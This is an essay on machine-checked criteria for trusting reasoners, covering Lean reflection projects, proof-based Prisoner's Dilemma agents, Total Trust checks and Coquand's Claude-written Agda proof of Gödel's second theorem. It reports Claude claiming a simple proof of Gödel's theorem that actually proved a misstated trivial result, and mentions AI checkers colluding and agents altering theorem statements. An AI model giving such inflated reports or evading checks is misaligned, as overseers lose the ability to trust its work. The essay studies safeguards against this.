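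The project starts from a very weak theory, T₀. Its formulas consist of atomic sentences such as p and q, the absurdity ⊥, implications A → B, and formulas prov φ, which stand for "T₀ derives φ". Its axioms are all formulas of these forms:

1. A → (B → A)
2. (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
3. ⊥ → A

The only rule of inference is modus ponens, which gives B from A and A → B.

A separate definition in Lean fixes which formulas are true. Every atomic sentence is either true or false, ⊥ is false, and A → B is false only if A is true and B is false. The formula prov φ is true exactly when T₀ derives φ. A proposer who wants to extend the theory submits a pattern for new axioms and a soundness certificate, which is a Lean proof that every formula with that pattern is true whichever atomic sentences are true. The main theorem, called climb_sound, is:

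> If every added pattern has a soundness certificate, the extended theory derives only true formulas.

The proof goes through a derivation step by step. The axioms of T₀ are true by their truth tables, the certificates show that the added axioms are true, and modus ponens preserves truth. Therefore, no extended theory derives ⊥.

The first extension adds Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. If p is true, the whole formula is true. If p is false, then p → q is true, so (p → q) → p is false and the whole formula is true.

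T₀ can't derive Peirce's law. The project's proof uses three truth values, written here as 0, ½ and 1. A → B has the value 1 if A's value is no greater than B's, and otherwise it has B's value. The axioms of T₀ then always have the value 1, and modus ponens applied to formulas with the value 1 yields only formulas with the value 1. But if p is ½ and q is 0, then p → q is 0, (p → q) → p is 1, and Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is ½.

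Lean has therefore confirmed that the extended theory meets every condition for being better than T₀ by the sound-theory criterion. The extended theory is sound, and it proves all the theorems of T₀ and at least one more.

However, this series of improvements soon ends, because T₀ with Peirce's law is classical propositional logic, which already derives every formula that is true by its truth table. The only truths left to add concern prov.

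The project also includes a program that prompts a language model for extensions and passes them to Lean. In a typical run, the model generates Peirce's law, double-negation elimination (((φ → ⊥) → ⊥) → φ) and a law called *consequentia mirabilis* (((φ → ⊥) → φ) → φ). The gate can admit all three because they are all true. But over T₀ each of them implies the other two, so the first one admitted makes the other two redundant. The gate checks only that an extension is sound, not that it adds anything. The proofs that T₀ can't derive Peirce's law or its own consistency are separate, and people supplied them in advance.

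The second extension adds local reflection for T₀, which consists of all formulas of the form prov φ → φ. Its certificate is the Lean proof that T₀ is sound. Taking φ to be ⊥ gives prov ⊥ → ⊥, which expresses that T₀ is consistent. T₀ can't derive this formula. In the model with three truth values, prov ⊥ may have the value 1, and then prov ⊥ → ⊥ has the value 0.

T₀ fails to prove its consistency because it has no axioms or rules about prov, so prov φ is just another atomic sentence in T₀. It can't even derive prov (p → p), although it derives p → p. The result looks like Gödel's second theorem followed by the first step of a progression of theories, but the reason for it is much simpler. Gödel's argument relies on the fact that PA proves □A whenever it proves A. A program can also decide which formulas T₀ derives, which is impossible for PA if PA is consistent.

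The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise either, because none of these theories has to prove its successor sound. Lean, which is stronger than all of them, proves each one sound. Anyone who accepts an extension therefore relies on Lean, and the theories can gain only axioms that Lean could already prove true. This is useful for improving a weak reasoner under the supervision of a strong one. Improving Lean itself this way would require a still stronger theory in which to prove the improvement sound.

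The project's documentation describes it as a skeleton with one reflection step. Currently, prov refers only to T₀, so reflection for the extended theory would need a new symbol. This would take about 50 lines of code by the documentation's estimate, and climb_sound would supply the soundness proofs. Continuing past all the finite steps would take more work, including a way to handle reflection for formulas of different complexity.

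### Programs that read each other's code

Some programs search for proofs about each other and act on what they find. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use Lean to prove how such programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers are concerned that AI agents meant to check each other's work might collude instead.

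A. M. Berns had already formalised programs of this kind in a Lean library called ModalAgents. The library doesn't represent how a program runs, and its programs can use proofs of any length. Duclaux and colleagues limit each program to proofs of at most k symbols. Their proof system, S, is PA with an extra constant for each of the two actions.

The main example is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof in the formal system S, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Since S proves only true sentences, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Lean proves that S is sound, which S cannot prove about itself.

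It's harder to see what DupocBot does against a copy of itself, since each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. A version of Löb's theorem with length limits gives the answer:

> Suppose S proves that, for all k above some number, if φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ(k) holds. Then for all large enough k, φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.

Let φ(k) be the statement "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". S can prove from the program's code that DupocBot cooperates if φ(k) has a proof within the limit. By the theorem, such a proof exists for every large enough k, so both copies find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem helps the copies cooperate, even though it prevents a theory from proving that an equally strong theory is sound, because each copy needs a proof only of what the other will do.

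Critch, Dennis and Russell derived the same result in 2022 by assuming that S can confirm a proof of n symbols with another proof whose length is proportional to n. For their own system, Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a degree-16 polynomial in n, and show that it is enough for the result. The Lean theorem doesn't specify how large k must be. Nobody has run these searches to completion, which would be impractical, so the results describe what the programs would do if the searches were completed.

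The formalisation also settles, at least for this proof system, what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which Critch and colleagues had left open. CupodBot is DupocBot with the two actions exchanged, so it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The axioms of S treat the two actions alike, so exchanging the actions throughout a proof produces another proof of the same length. DupocBot therefore finds a proof that CupodBot will cooperate exactly when CupodBot finds a proof that DupocBot will defect. If both found their proofs, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, making both conclusions false. So neither finds a proof, and DupocBot defects while CupodBot cooperates, whatever k is.

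Another result corrects a published example. A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". Critch and colleagues had stated that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but it defects against everyone once k is large enough. If DIMCID finds a proof of the quoted sentence, it defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the whole sentence is true. Because a proof would make the sentence true in this way, the bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that a proof exists for such k.

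### When a failed search is hard to certify

Some pairings remain undecided because a program needs to prove that another program's search will fail, and such a proof can take more symbols than the search allows. Suppose that whenever a search with limit k failed, S could prove within k symbols what the program would do as a result. Consider AntiBot, which looks for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

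1. If AntiBot found such a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved a falsehood. So the search fails and AntiBot defects.
2. By the supposition, S can then prove within k symbols that AntiBot defects.
3. The search would have found that proof, which contradicts step 1.

So the supposition is false. This affects DupocBot against CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's. CupodTrollBot defects if it finds a proof and otherwise cooperates. The search fails against DupocBot, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. But DupocBot can cooperate in return only if it proves, within k symbols, that CupodTrollBot cooperates after CupodTrollBot's own search of length k has failed.

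Duclaux and colleagues show that if such a proof fits, then S can prove in about k symbols that S has no contradiction of about k symbols. Friedman's lower bound on such proofs allows this, but nobody knows whether it is possible. Lean therefore verifies two conditional results. If the proof fits, both programs cooperate, and if it doesn't, only CupodTrollBot cooperates.

In the main set of eight programs, 34 of the 36 pairings have definite outcomes for every large enough k, and the other two depend on the same open question. For their simulations, Duclaux and colleagues first assume that the proofs don't fit, then repeat the analysis assuming that they do.

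A program called PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. If the opponent searches for proofs in PA, PrudentBot must prove that this search fails, which PA can't do without assuming its own consistency. When proofs can be any length, PrudentBot solves this by running the check in a stronger theory, PA with Con(PA) added. Duclaux and colleagues point out that when proof length is limited, the only remedy is a larger limit.

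*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) covers nine such programs and has a theorem for each of the 45 pairings. People wrote the original Lean proofs, and an automated system based on AI agents later proved 40 of the 45 again without help.

A trustor may also have to deal with agents whose code nobody can read. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* considers agents that declare whether they will cooperate in a Stag Hunt, and software that binds them to their declarations. In this game, both players do best by cooperating, but one who cooperates alone does badly. Lean confirms that declaring cooperation is never worse for an agent than declaring defection, and is sometimes better. The proof assumes that the software relies on a truthful oracle. The Lean code states this assumption and includes one oracle that satisfies it and one that doesn't. For a real system, someone would still have to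 establish that the oracle is truthful.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

In *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic*, Coquand (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude wrote about 50,000 lines of proof for the proof assistant Agda. Coquand wrote none of the code. The theorem concerns a system of arithmetic that is weaker than PA and has no quantifiers.

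Claude first worked alone, from a paper that contained a false theorem. After several days it still couldn't prove that theorem, but it reported that it had found another way to prove Gödel's theorem. Coquand was impressed until he read the formal statement, which had very little to do with Gödel's theorem.

He then switched to lecture notes from 1963 by R. Guard. These use a function, thmT, that lists the codes of the system's theorems as thmT(0), thmT(1), thmT(2) and so on. The system's consistency is the formula thmT(x) ≠ code(0 = 1), which states that 0 = 1 is nowhere on the list. Gödel's second theorem then becomes:

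> If the system derives thmT(x) ≠ code(0 = 1), then it derives 0 = 1.

Guard's notes specified that every theorem appears on the list, but not that everything on the list is a theorem. This gap allows a trivial proof, which Claude claimed as a very simple proof of Gödel's theorem. Suppose the list contains 0 = 1 at position 12, even though the system is consistent. The system can derive thmT(12) = code(0 = 1) by calculation, so it would be inconsistent if it also derived thmT(x) ≠ code(0 = 1). A consistent system therefore cannot derive the inequality, but this does not show whether it can prove its own consistency.

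In the final version, thmT gives the code of 0 = 0 whenever its input doesn't represent a valid derivation. Since 0 = 0 is a theorem, the list now contains only theorems. Coquand also had to supply some of the mathematics. For example, he gave Claude a technique for reasoning inside the system and told it to prove, by induction within the system, that the codes of numerals contain no variables.

Agda could not have caught the mistake, because every step followed from the definitions. This is the specification risk that Freer and Subramanian describe. In a section it wrote for Coquand's paper, Claude calls the system's fourteen axiom schemes and three rules the "complete trusted base". They determine what the system derives, but a reader also needs to check the definition of thmT, where the earlier version went wrong.

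What people have to read can still be much shorter than the proof. Duclaux and colleagues' formalisation has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by Claude models over two months. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements themselves, and they identify ten definitions that every result depends on. Someone who accepts the underlying logic library can read those ten definitions and the theorem of interest, and rely on Lean to check the rest.

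### Which criteria have checked theorems

Coquand found only one earlier published machine-checked proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lawrence Paulson's in Isabelle for a theory of finite sets. But Saitou and Noguchi's Lean library *Foundation*, which Duclaux and colleagues built on, also contains both incompleteness theorems. The table groups the main machine-checked results by the question they relate to.

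| Question | What the theorem states | Proof assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Does a theory prove more truths? | No consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency (*Foundation*) | Lean |
| Does a theory prove more truths? | Extensions with soundness certificates derive only truths (*climber*) | Lean |
| Does a new system keep the old answers? | Admitted changes preserve the values of programs without side effects (*lean-emerald*) | Lean |
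| Are proofs shorter? | Adding an undecided sentence shortens some proofs by more than any given computable function allows (Saitou and Noguchi) | Lean |
| Are proofs shorter? | Boolos's conclusion follows by a short second-order argument (Ketland) | Isabelle |
| Can a program safely act on proofs? | DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it (Duclaux and colleagues) | Lean |

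Most of these results concern proofs and programs, which are easy to represent in proof assistants. The earlier comparisons used results about probabilities, covering accuracy dominance, Total Trust, calibration and the Blackwell order. Those results come from papers with conventional proofs.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved on paper that logical inductors exist, but nobody seems to have published a machine-checked proof. Such a proof would have to define what a trader can compute in polynomial time and verify the search for prices that no trader can beat. The Lean proofs in Demski's working notes concern the later question of when one inductor should trust another. People still have to check whether the formal statements in those proofs match the intended claims.

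## Which criterion a machine-checked trust argument can target

A trust argument ends with a claim about a particular trustee, so the kernel has to check the proof and someone has to show that the definitions describe that trustee. For each criterion, we can write down the theorem a kernel would check and then ask what the trustor still has to assume.

### Extending a theory

For the sound-theory criterion, the theorem is:

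T′ proves every sentence that T proves and at least one that T does not. Every sentence that T′ proves is true.

A trustor who reasons in T can often prove that T′ keeps all of T's theorems, for example when T′ is T with an extra axiom. But the trustor can't prove that T′ adds a theorem B, because that requires proving that T does not prove B. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so this would imply that T is consistent, which a consistent T cannot prove. The Löbian obstacle also prevents the trustor from proving that T′ is sound. Both proofs need a stronger metatheory, which Lean provides for the small theories of the *climber* project.

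Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) show in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* what this requires when the theory is as strong as the proof assistant. They used HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), which can quantify over sets and functions as well as individuals. They started with a formal copy of HOL inside HOL4 and an earlier proof that everything the inner copy proves is true in all its models. They then built a model in which formulas of the inner copy mean the same as the corresponding HOL4 formulas. If the inner copy proves φ, then φ is true in this model, so HOL4 can conclude φ.

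HOL4 can't prove that such a model exists without a further assumption, because that would prove HOL4's own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar assume a type large enough to serve as a universe of sets. They aim to make this equivalent to assuming a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number that the usual operations of set theory can't reach from below. The inner copy lacks this assumption, so it can't repeat the argument for a further copy. For systems that replace themselves many times, they assume an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals and use model polymorphism, the method with a countdown.

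Another option is to keep the metatheory fixed. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *seeking collaborators* suggests research that assumes a fixed "meta level" in the learning algorithm, while the AI that the algorithm produces can still become very powerful. In the logical setting, this would mean using one checker throughout, so nobody would have to prove a successor sound. The trustor would still have to assume that the checker's logic is sound.

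### A faster theory with no new claims

A trustor who only wants answers sooner can aim for conservativity:

> For every sentence A in the language of T, if T′ proves A, then T proves A.

T itself can prove this in some useful cases. For example, PA proves it about ACA₀, whose proofs can be far shorter than PA's. PA can therefore also prove that if PA is consistent, so is ACA₀. This lets the trustor certify a successor that is faster but no stronger.

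However, this shows only that ACA₀ is as reliable as PA, and the Löbian obstacle still prevents the trustor from inferring A from an ACA₀ proof of A. Weaver's rule for acting on sentences known to be provable would let an agent use a finished ACA₀ proof, but not a successor's future proofs. The agent would also still rely on the soundness of PA.

Conservativity also doesn't guarantee that the successor is faster. A kernel can confirm that a particular ACA₀ proof is short, but not that the successor will find short proofs of the theorems the trustor cares about.

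### Accuracy in every world

To show that credences q dominate credences p, a kernel would check:

> For every world w, S(q, w) < S(p, w).

When there are finitely many worlds, the credences are fractions and the score is the Brier score, the check is simple arithmetic. For the two rain forecasts (0.95, 0.55) and (0.75, 0.75), it takes three comparisons. The trustor still has to choose the score and make sure the list of worlds is complete.

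A proof assistant could also check the general theorem of Predd and colleagues that every incoherent assignment has a coherent dominator. Pruss proves his extension to non-additive scores geometrically, using the hyperplane separation theorem, which states that a flat surface can separate any two convex sets that don't overlap. Lean's library already includes a good deal of convex analysis. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) builds on it to prove when a sum of separate values can represent a person's preferences.

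But since no coherent assignment dominates another, the most a kernel could confirm about two coherent reasoners is that the criterion doesn't rank them.

In mathematics, asking for a good score on every question instead of in every world does not avoid this unless the problem can be solved exactly. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) points out that the best choice is otherwise a probability of 1/2 for everything. A program that always gives 1/2 has a Brier score of 0.25 on each question. To have a better worst score, a program must put every probability on the correct side of 1/2, and rounding those probabilities to 0 or 1 would then answer every question correctly.

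### Total Trust as a finite calculation

Total Trust covers every quantity and every threshold, so no program can check the cases one by one. With finitely many worlds, however, checking it reduces to a finite number of linear problems.

Subtracting t from a quantity lowers everyone's estimate of it by t, so it is enough to consider a threshold of 0. For any quantity X, let A be the set of worlds in which the expert's estimate of X is at least 0. Total Trust fails exactly when, for some non-empty A, there are values X(w) that satisfy three conditions:

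1. The expert's estimate of X is at least 0 in every world in A.
2. The expert's estimate of X is below 0 in every world outside A.
3. The sum of p(w)·X(w) over the worlds in A is below 0, where p is the trustor's probability function.

The theorem for the kernel is therefore:

> For every non-empty set A of worlds, no X satisfies all three conditions.

For each A, these conditions are linear inequalities in the unknown values X(w), and linear programming can determine whether they have a solution. (Multiplying X by a large enough number turns "below 0" into "at most −1", which standard solvers can handle.) With n worlds, there are 2ⁿ − 1 linear programs to solve.

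Dorst and colleagues give an example with two worlds, a and b. The trustor gives each world a probability of 0.5. The expert's probabilities for a and b are (0.9, 0.1) if a is the actual world and (0.2, 0.8) if b is. Let x be the value of X in a and y its value in b. The expert's estimates in the two worlds are then

> E_a = 0.9x + 0.1y and E_b = 0.2x + 0.8y.

There are three non-empty sets of worlds to check.

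| Set A | What a failure would require | Equation that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| a only | E_a ≥ 0, E_b < 0 and x < 0 | 7x = 8E_a − E_b |
| b only | E_b ≥ 0, E_a < 0 and y < 0 | 7y = 9E_b − 2E_a |
| a and b | E_a ≥ 0, E_b ≥ 0 and 0.5x + 0.5y < 0 | 0.5x + 0.5y = (3/7)E_a + (4/7)E_b |

When A contains only a, 8E_a is 7.2x + 0.8y, and subtracting E_b leaves 7x. If E_a is at least 0 and E_b is negative, then 7x is positive, so x is positive. The argument for b is the same with the roles of a and b exchanged. When A contains both worlds, the trustor's estimate is a weighted average of two numbers that are at least 0, so it can't be negative. Total Trust therefore holds.

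Farkas's lemma guarantees that such equations exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. An untrusted solver can search for them, and the kernel only has to check the arithmetic. If Total Trust fails, the solver can produce a bet that shows the failure, such as the bet on the better doctor that the overly humble expert always loses.

The number of sets doubles with each extra world. With n worlds, the conditions in Theorem 4.1 of Dorst and colleagues take at most n + 1 linear problems to check, one for each function the expert might have and one for the trustor's. For 20 worlds, that is at most 21 problems instead of 1,048,575. The kernel would also need a formal proof of Theorem 4.1, but after that each check would be short.

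Without the shortcut, the kernel might take too long to evaluate so many certificates. Lean can run compiled code instead, but the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the result then also depends on the compiler, and that external checkers can't recheck it.

Most advisers deserve trust only on some questions. If a question has two answers, such as rain or no rain, the check for trust is simpler. For each probability p that the adviser might announce for rain, the trustor's own probability of rain must be at least p after learning that the adviser's is at least p, and at most p after learning that the adviser's is at most p. Alice always announces one of four probabilities, so checking her takes eight comparisons.

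The theorem for the two worlds a and b is about a short list of fractions, so a weak theory of arithmetic can prove it, no matter how strong a theory the expert uses. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to reasoners who use probabilities. The trustor avoids the obstacle here because the theorem covers only what the trustor expects, not whether the expert's claims are true.

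The trustor's beliefs about the expert therefore remain an input. This expert passes the test only if the trustor's probability for world a is between 0.2 and 0.9. Suppose it is 0.95, and a bet loses 1 in world a and pays 10 in world b. The expert accepts the bet in both worlds, estimating a gain of 0.1 in a and 7.8 in b, but the trustor expects to lose 0.45. The expert's probabilities are also an input. If the expert actually assigns probability 0.2 to world a when a is the actual world and 0.9 when it isn't, the equations in the table are still correct, but they describe a different expert.

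The Blackwell order also reduces to a linear problem. To show that one source ranks above another, a solver has to find a rule that reproduces the second source's signals by randomly replacing the first's. The kernel can check the rule by multiplication, but someone has to justify the signal frequencies.

### Calibration and running time

Calibration theorems need fewer assumptions about the world. For Foster and Hart's randomised forecaster, the theorem would be:

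> For every ε > 0, there are a grid of forecasts and a number T₀ such that, for every T ≥ T₀ and every way of choosing the weather without knowing that day's random choice, the expected calibration score after T days is at most ε.

A kernel can check this theorem for the algorithm, but someone must make sure that the real program's random numbers are unpredictable.

A kernel can also confirm that a reasoner's past forecasts had a calibration score of 0.01, but this implies nothing about its future forecasts. A program could store the answers to 1,000 old questions, score perfectly on them and still give every new statement a probability of 0.99.

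Learning about new cases from old ones requires assuming that they are similar. Suppose a forecaster has said 70 per cent on 1,000 occasions, and the cases are independent and come from the same source as future ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the observed frequency is within 4.3 percentage points of the true one. A kernel can check the inequality but not whether the cases meet these assumptions. Lu's conditions for trusting a successor's test score include a separately justified allowance for differences between the test and real use.

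For running time, the theorem would be:

> For every input x, program B gives the same answer as program A and takes no more steps.

In Lean, two sorting programs that always return the same list are equal as functions, even if one is far slower. To compare their speed, the engineer has to define what counts as a step and prove how many steps each program takes. The definition of a step is the cost model, and the trustor has to judge whether it represents the real machine. For example, Lu's count of checker calls left out other work.

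The theorem for logical inductors would be that no efficient trader exploits the market. A kernel could check a proof of this for Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee a good price for any sentence on any particular day.

### Systems without a short specification

The classifier that judged whether white blood cells were blasts shows a problem with learned systems. Nobody can write a short formula that picks out exactly the images of blasts, so a kernel can't check the claim that the classifier is right about every image. The targets differ in how much they depend on such a formula.

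| Target | What the theorem guarantees | What remains assumed | Use with a learned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Every theorem is true | The metatheory is sound | Covers only answers that come with proofs |
| Conservativity | No claims beyond the trustor's own theory | The trustor's theory is sound | Covers only answers that come with proofs |
| Dominance | A better score in every listed world | The list of worlds and the score | Can correct incoherent probabilities |
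| Total Trust | The trustor expects to do at least as well in every decision | The trustor's beliefs about the expert | Needs evidence for those beliefs |
| Calibration | A small long-run error on every sequence | Prompt news of outcomes, unpredictable random choices | Can correct the system's outputs |
| Running time | The same answers in no more steps | The cost model | "The same answers" is hard to prove after retraining |
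| No cheap exploitation | No efficient trader wins without limit | The axioms behind the proved sentences | No known proof for a trained network |

Soundness gives the strongest guarantee about individual answers. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a learned system that gets this guarantee without any theorem about the system itself. The agent can rewrite its own tools and methods, but a problem counts as solved only when a trusted copy of Lean accepts the proof, whatever the agent reports. This works well for mathematics, but not for tasks like diagnosis, where answers don't come with proofs.

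Foster and Hart's simple rule for calibeating is more promising for diagnoses. Its error bound holds for any source of labels, so the proof doesn't have to depend on how a neural network works internally. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and people must eventually find out which cells were blasts.

Total Trust supports a stronger conclusion because it covers every decision the trustor might face. It requires probabilities for what the network will output in each possible world, and the main evidence for these is usually a test record. The kernel can check that relying on the network follows from the trustor's probabilities, but it can't check whether the test record justifies those probabilities.

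Some developers use one learned system to judge another. Lu proves that if each check is wrong with probability at most 1/3 and the checks are independent, the majority of N checks is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18). With 55 checks, this bound is below 5 per cent. But if a learned judge makes the same mistake on every check, the majority will make it too. Lu therefore requires separate evidence that the judge's verdicts are related to correct answers.

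### Is verification the purpose?

Researchers disagree about whether the main purpose of a criterion for good reasoning is to be verified. Demski and colleagues say they want their work on trust to help establish rigorously that an AI system has certain desirable properties and won't be motivated to remove them. On this view, a criterion that nobody can establish for a real system has not yet served that purpose. They admit that their theorems are a long way from yielding significant practical advice.

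In *Formal Methods and Artificial Intelligence*, Kumar (2017) considered proofs about AI systems premature because it was still unclear what to specify, but thought that a highly reliable system would need a formal argument. He suggested that formal methods could already help in studying how a system can reason about more powerful systems.

Other researchers in agent foundations say that verification was never a key motivation. They value the logical induction criterion because it helps explain what good reasoning is, not because someone could use it to certify a program free of errors. They compare AI developers to people trying to build a space rocket before the invention of calculus or orbital mechanics. Calculus and orbital mechanics would help the builders mainly by letting them understand what they were doing, even if they never checked every part by machine.

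Altair (2025) describes the work similarly in *Agent foundations*. He tries to find the right mathematical concepts for agents, as Alan Turing did for computation, and finds it hard to see how experiments would help. One reader objects that only observation can show whether a mathematical framework describes anything real, and adds that researchers could test theories of agency on people and current AI models. Another reader answers that thought experiments and mathematics have produced many of the most important scientific concepts, including Turing machines and information theory.

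The critic is right that proving a theorem about an ideal reasoner doesn't show that any real system resembles it. But this is a problem for understanding reasoning as well as for verification, because a verified property of the wrong model is no more useful than a clear description of it. No finite record can show whether a reasoner is a logical inductor, which is a serious defect in the criterion if the aim is verification. As a way to understand reasoning, the criterion has already succeeded, because it shows how a reasoner can trust its later self without contradiction.

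Formal checking can also serve the second aim. *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* notes that someone who mainly wants to expose flaws in informal reasoning may do best to add convenient tools to a prover without fully justifying them. This weakens the final claim of correctness but may reveal mistakes sooner. In *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, formalising the theorem about preferences exposed a false statement about uniqueness.

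Formalising a theorem doesn't always lead to new insight. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that if two people have a shared prior (the same starting probabilities), and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, then those current probabilities are equal. Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* contains a Lean proof of this theorem, written for a paper on keeping track of its assumptions. Aaronson, in *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, asked what the formalisation had taught anyone, since people had known for half a century that the theorem requires a shared prior. His complaint is reasonable for a short, well-understood theorem, but less so for recent results that few people have read.

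### From a correct proof to the right statement

The Lean Language Reference describes Lean's ordinary check as sufficient for everyday work. It recommends stricter checks for proofs that might be deliberately misleading, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. In the strictest procedure, a person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and a tool called comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox. Comparator then rechecks the proof and confirms that it proves that statement.

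The user still has to assume that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator and its sandbox work, that no bug affects all the checkers at once, and that the trusted statement is right. Some of these assumptions have already failed. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Ramana Kumar discovered a bug that let a malicious program trick the kernel into accepting a proof of any statement, even when the user ran comparator. The independent checker Nanoda didn't have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and a different bug in Nanoda. The Lean developers fixed the kernel in July 2026.

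Another danger is that an AI system might change the theorem it is trying to prove. The review program in *FormaTheoria* (2026) computes a digital fingerprint of every existing statement before the proving agent starts. It computes the fingerprints again at each stopping point, and if any have changed, it rejects the work and tells the agent to restore the originals.

A proof may also depend on extra axioms. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes an automatic test that lists the axioms behind each of the project's 56 declarations and flags any change. Lu treats this check as separate from whether the formal theorems cover everything a paper claims. Lu's own Lean project on self-improving agents contains no unfinished proofs or added axioms, but some statements in the accompanying paper don't have formal versions yet.

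None of these checks can detect a definition that was wrong from the start. Suppose an engineer decides that a trustor defers to an expert when, for every event, the trustor's own probability equals the average probability they expect the expert to give. This sounds plausible, but it gives the wrong result for both of these experts:

| Expert | Expert's probability for a, if a is actual | Expert's probability for a, if b is actual | Average the trustor expects | Passes the engineer's test? | Total Trust? |
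|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable expert | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | No | Yes |
| Anti-expert | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | Yes | No |

The trustor's own probability for a is 0.5 in both cases. A kernel would correctly confirm that the anti-expert meets the engineer's definition, but a trustor who relied on that result would lose every bet on which world is actual. The engineer could have found the mistake by testing the definition on one expert that should pass and one that should fail, much as Ondras did with two oracles.

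*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) argues that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. Miranda still thinks proof assistants make oversight much easier, because checking that a short statement has the right meaning takes far less work than checking a long proof. This argument is most convincing for a theorem like Fermat's, which mathematicians could state precisely for centuries before anyone proved it. It is less convincing for "this adviser deserves trust", because people still disagree about which of the proposed definitions is right.

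A comment on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes several places where meaning can get lost. What people want may differ from what they say they want, and what someone else writes in Lean may differ from both. People may also want something they would reject if they knew more.
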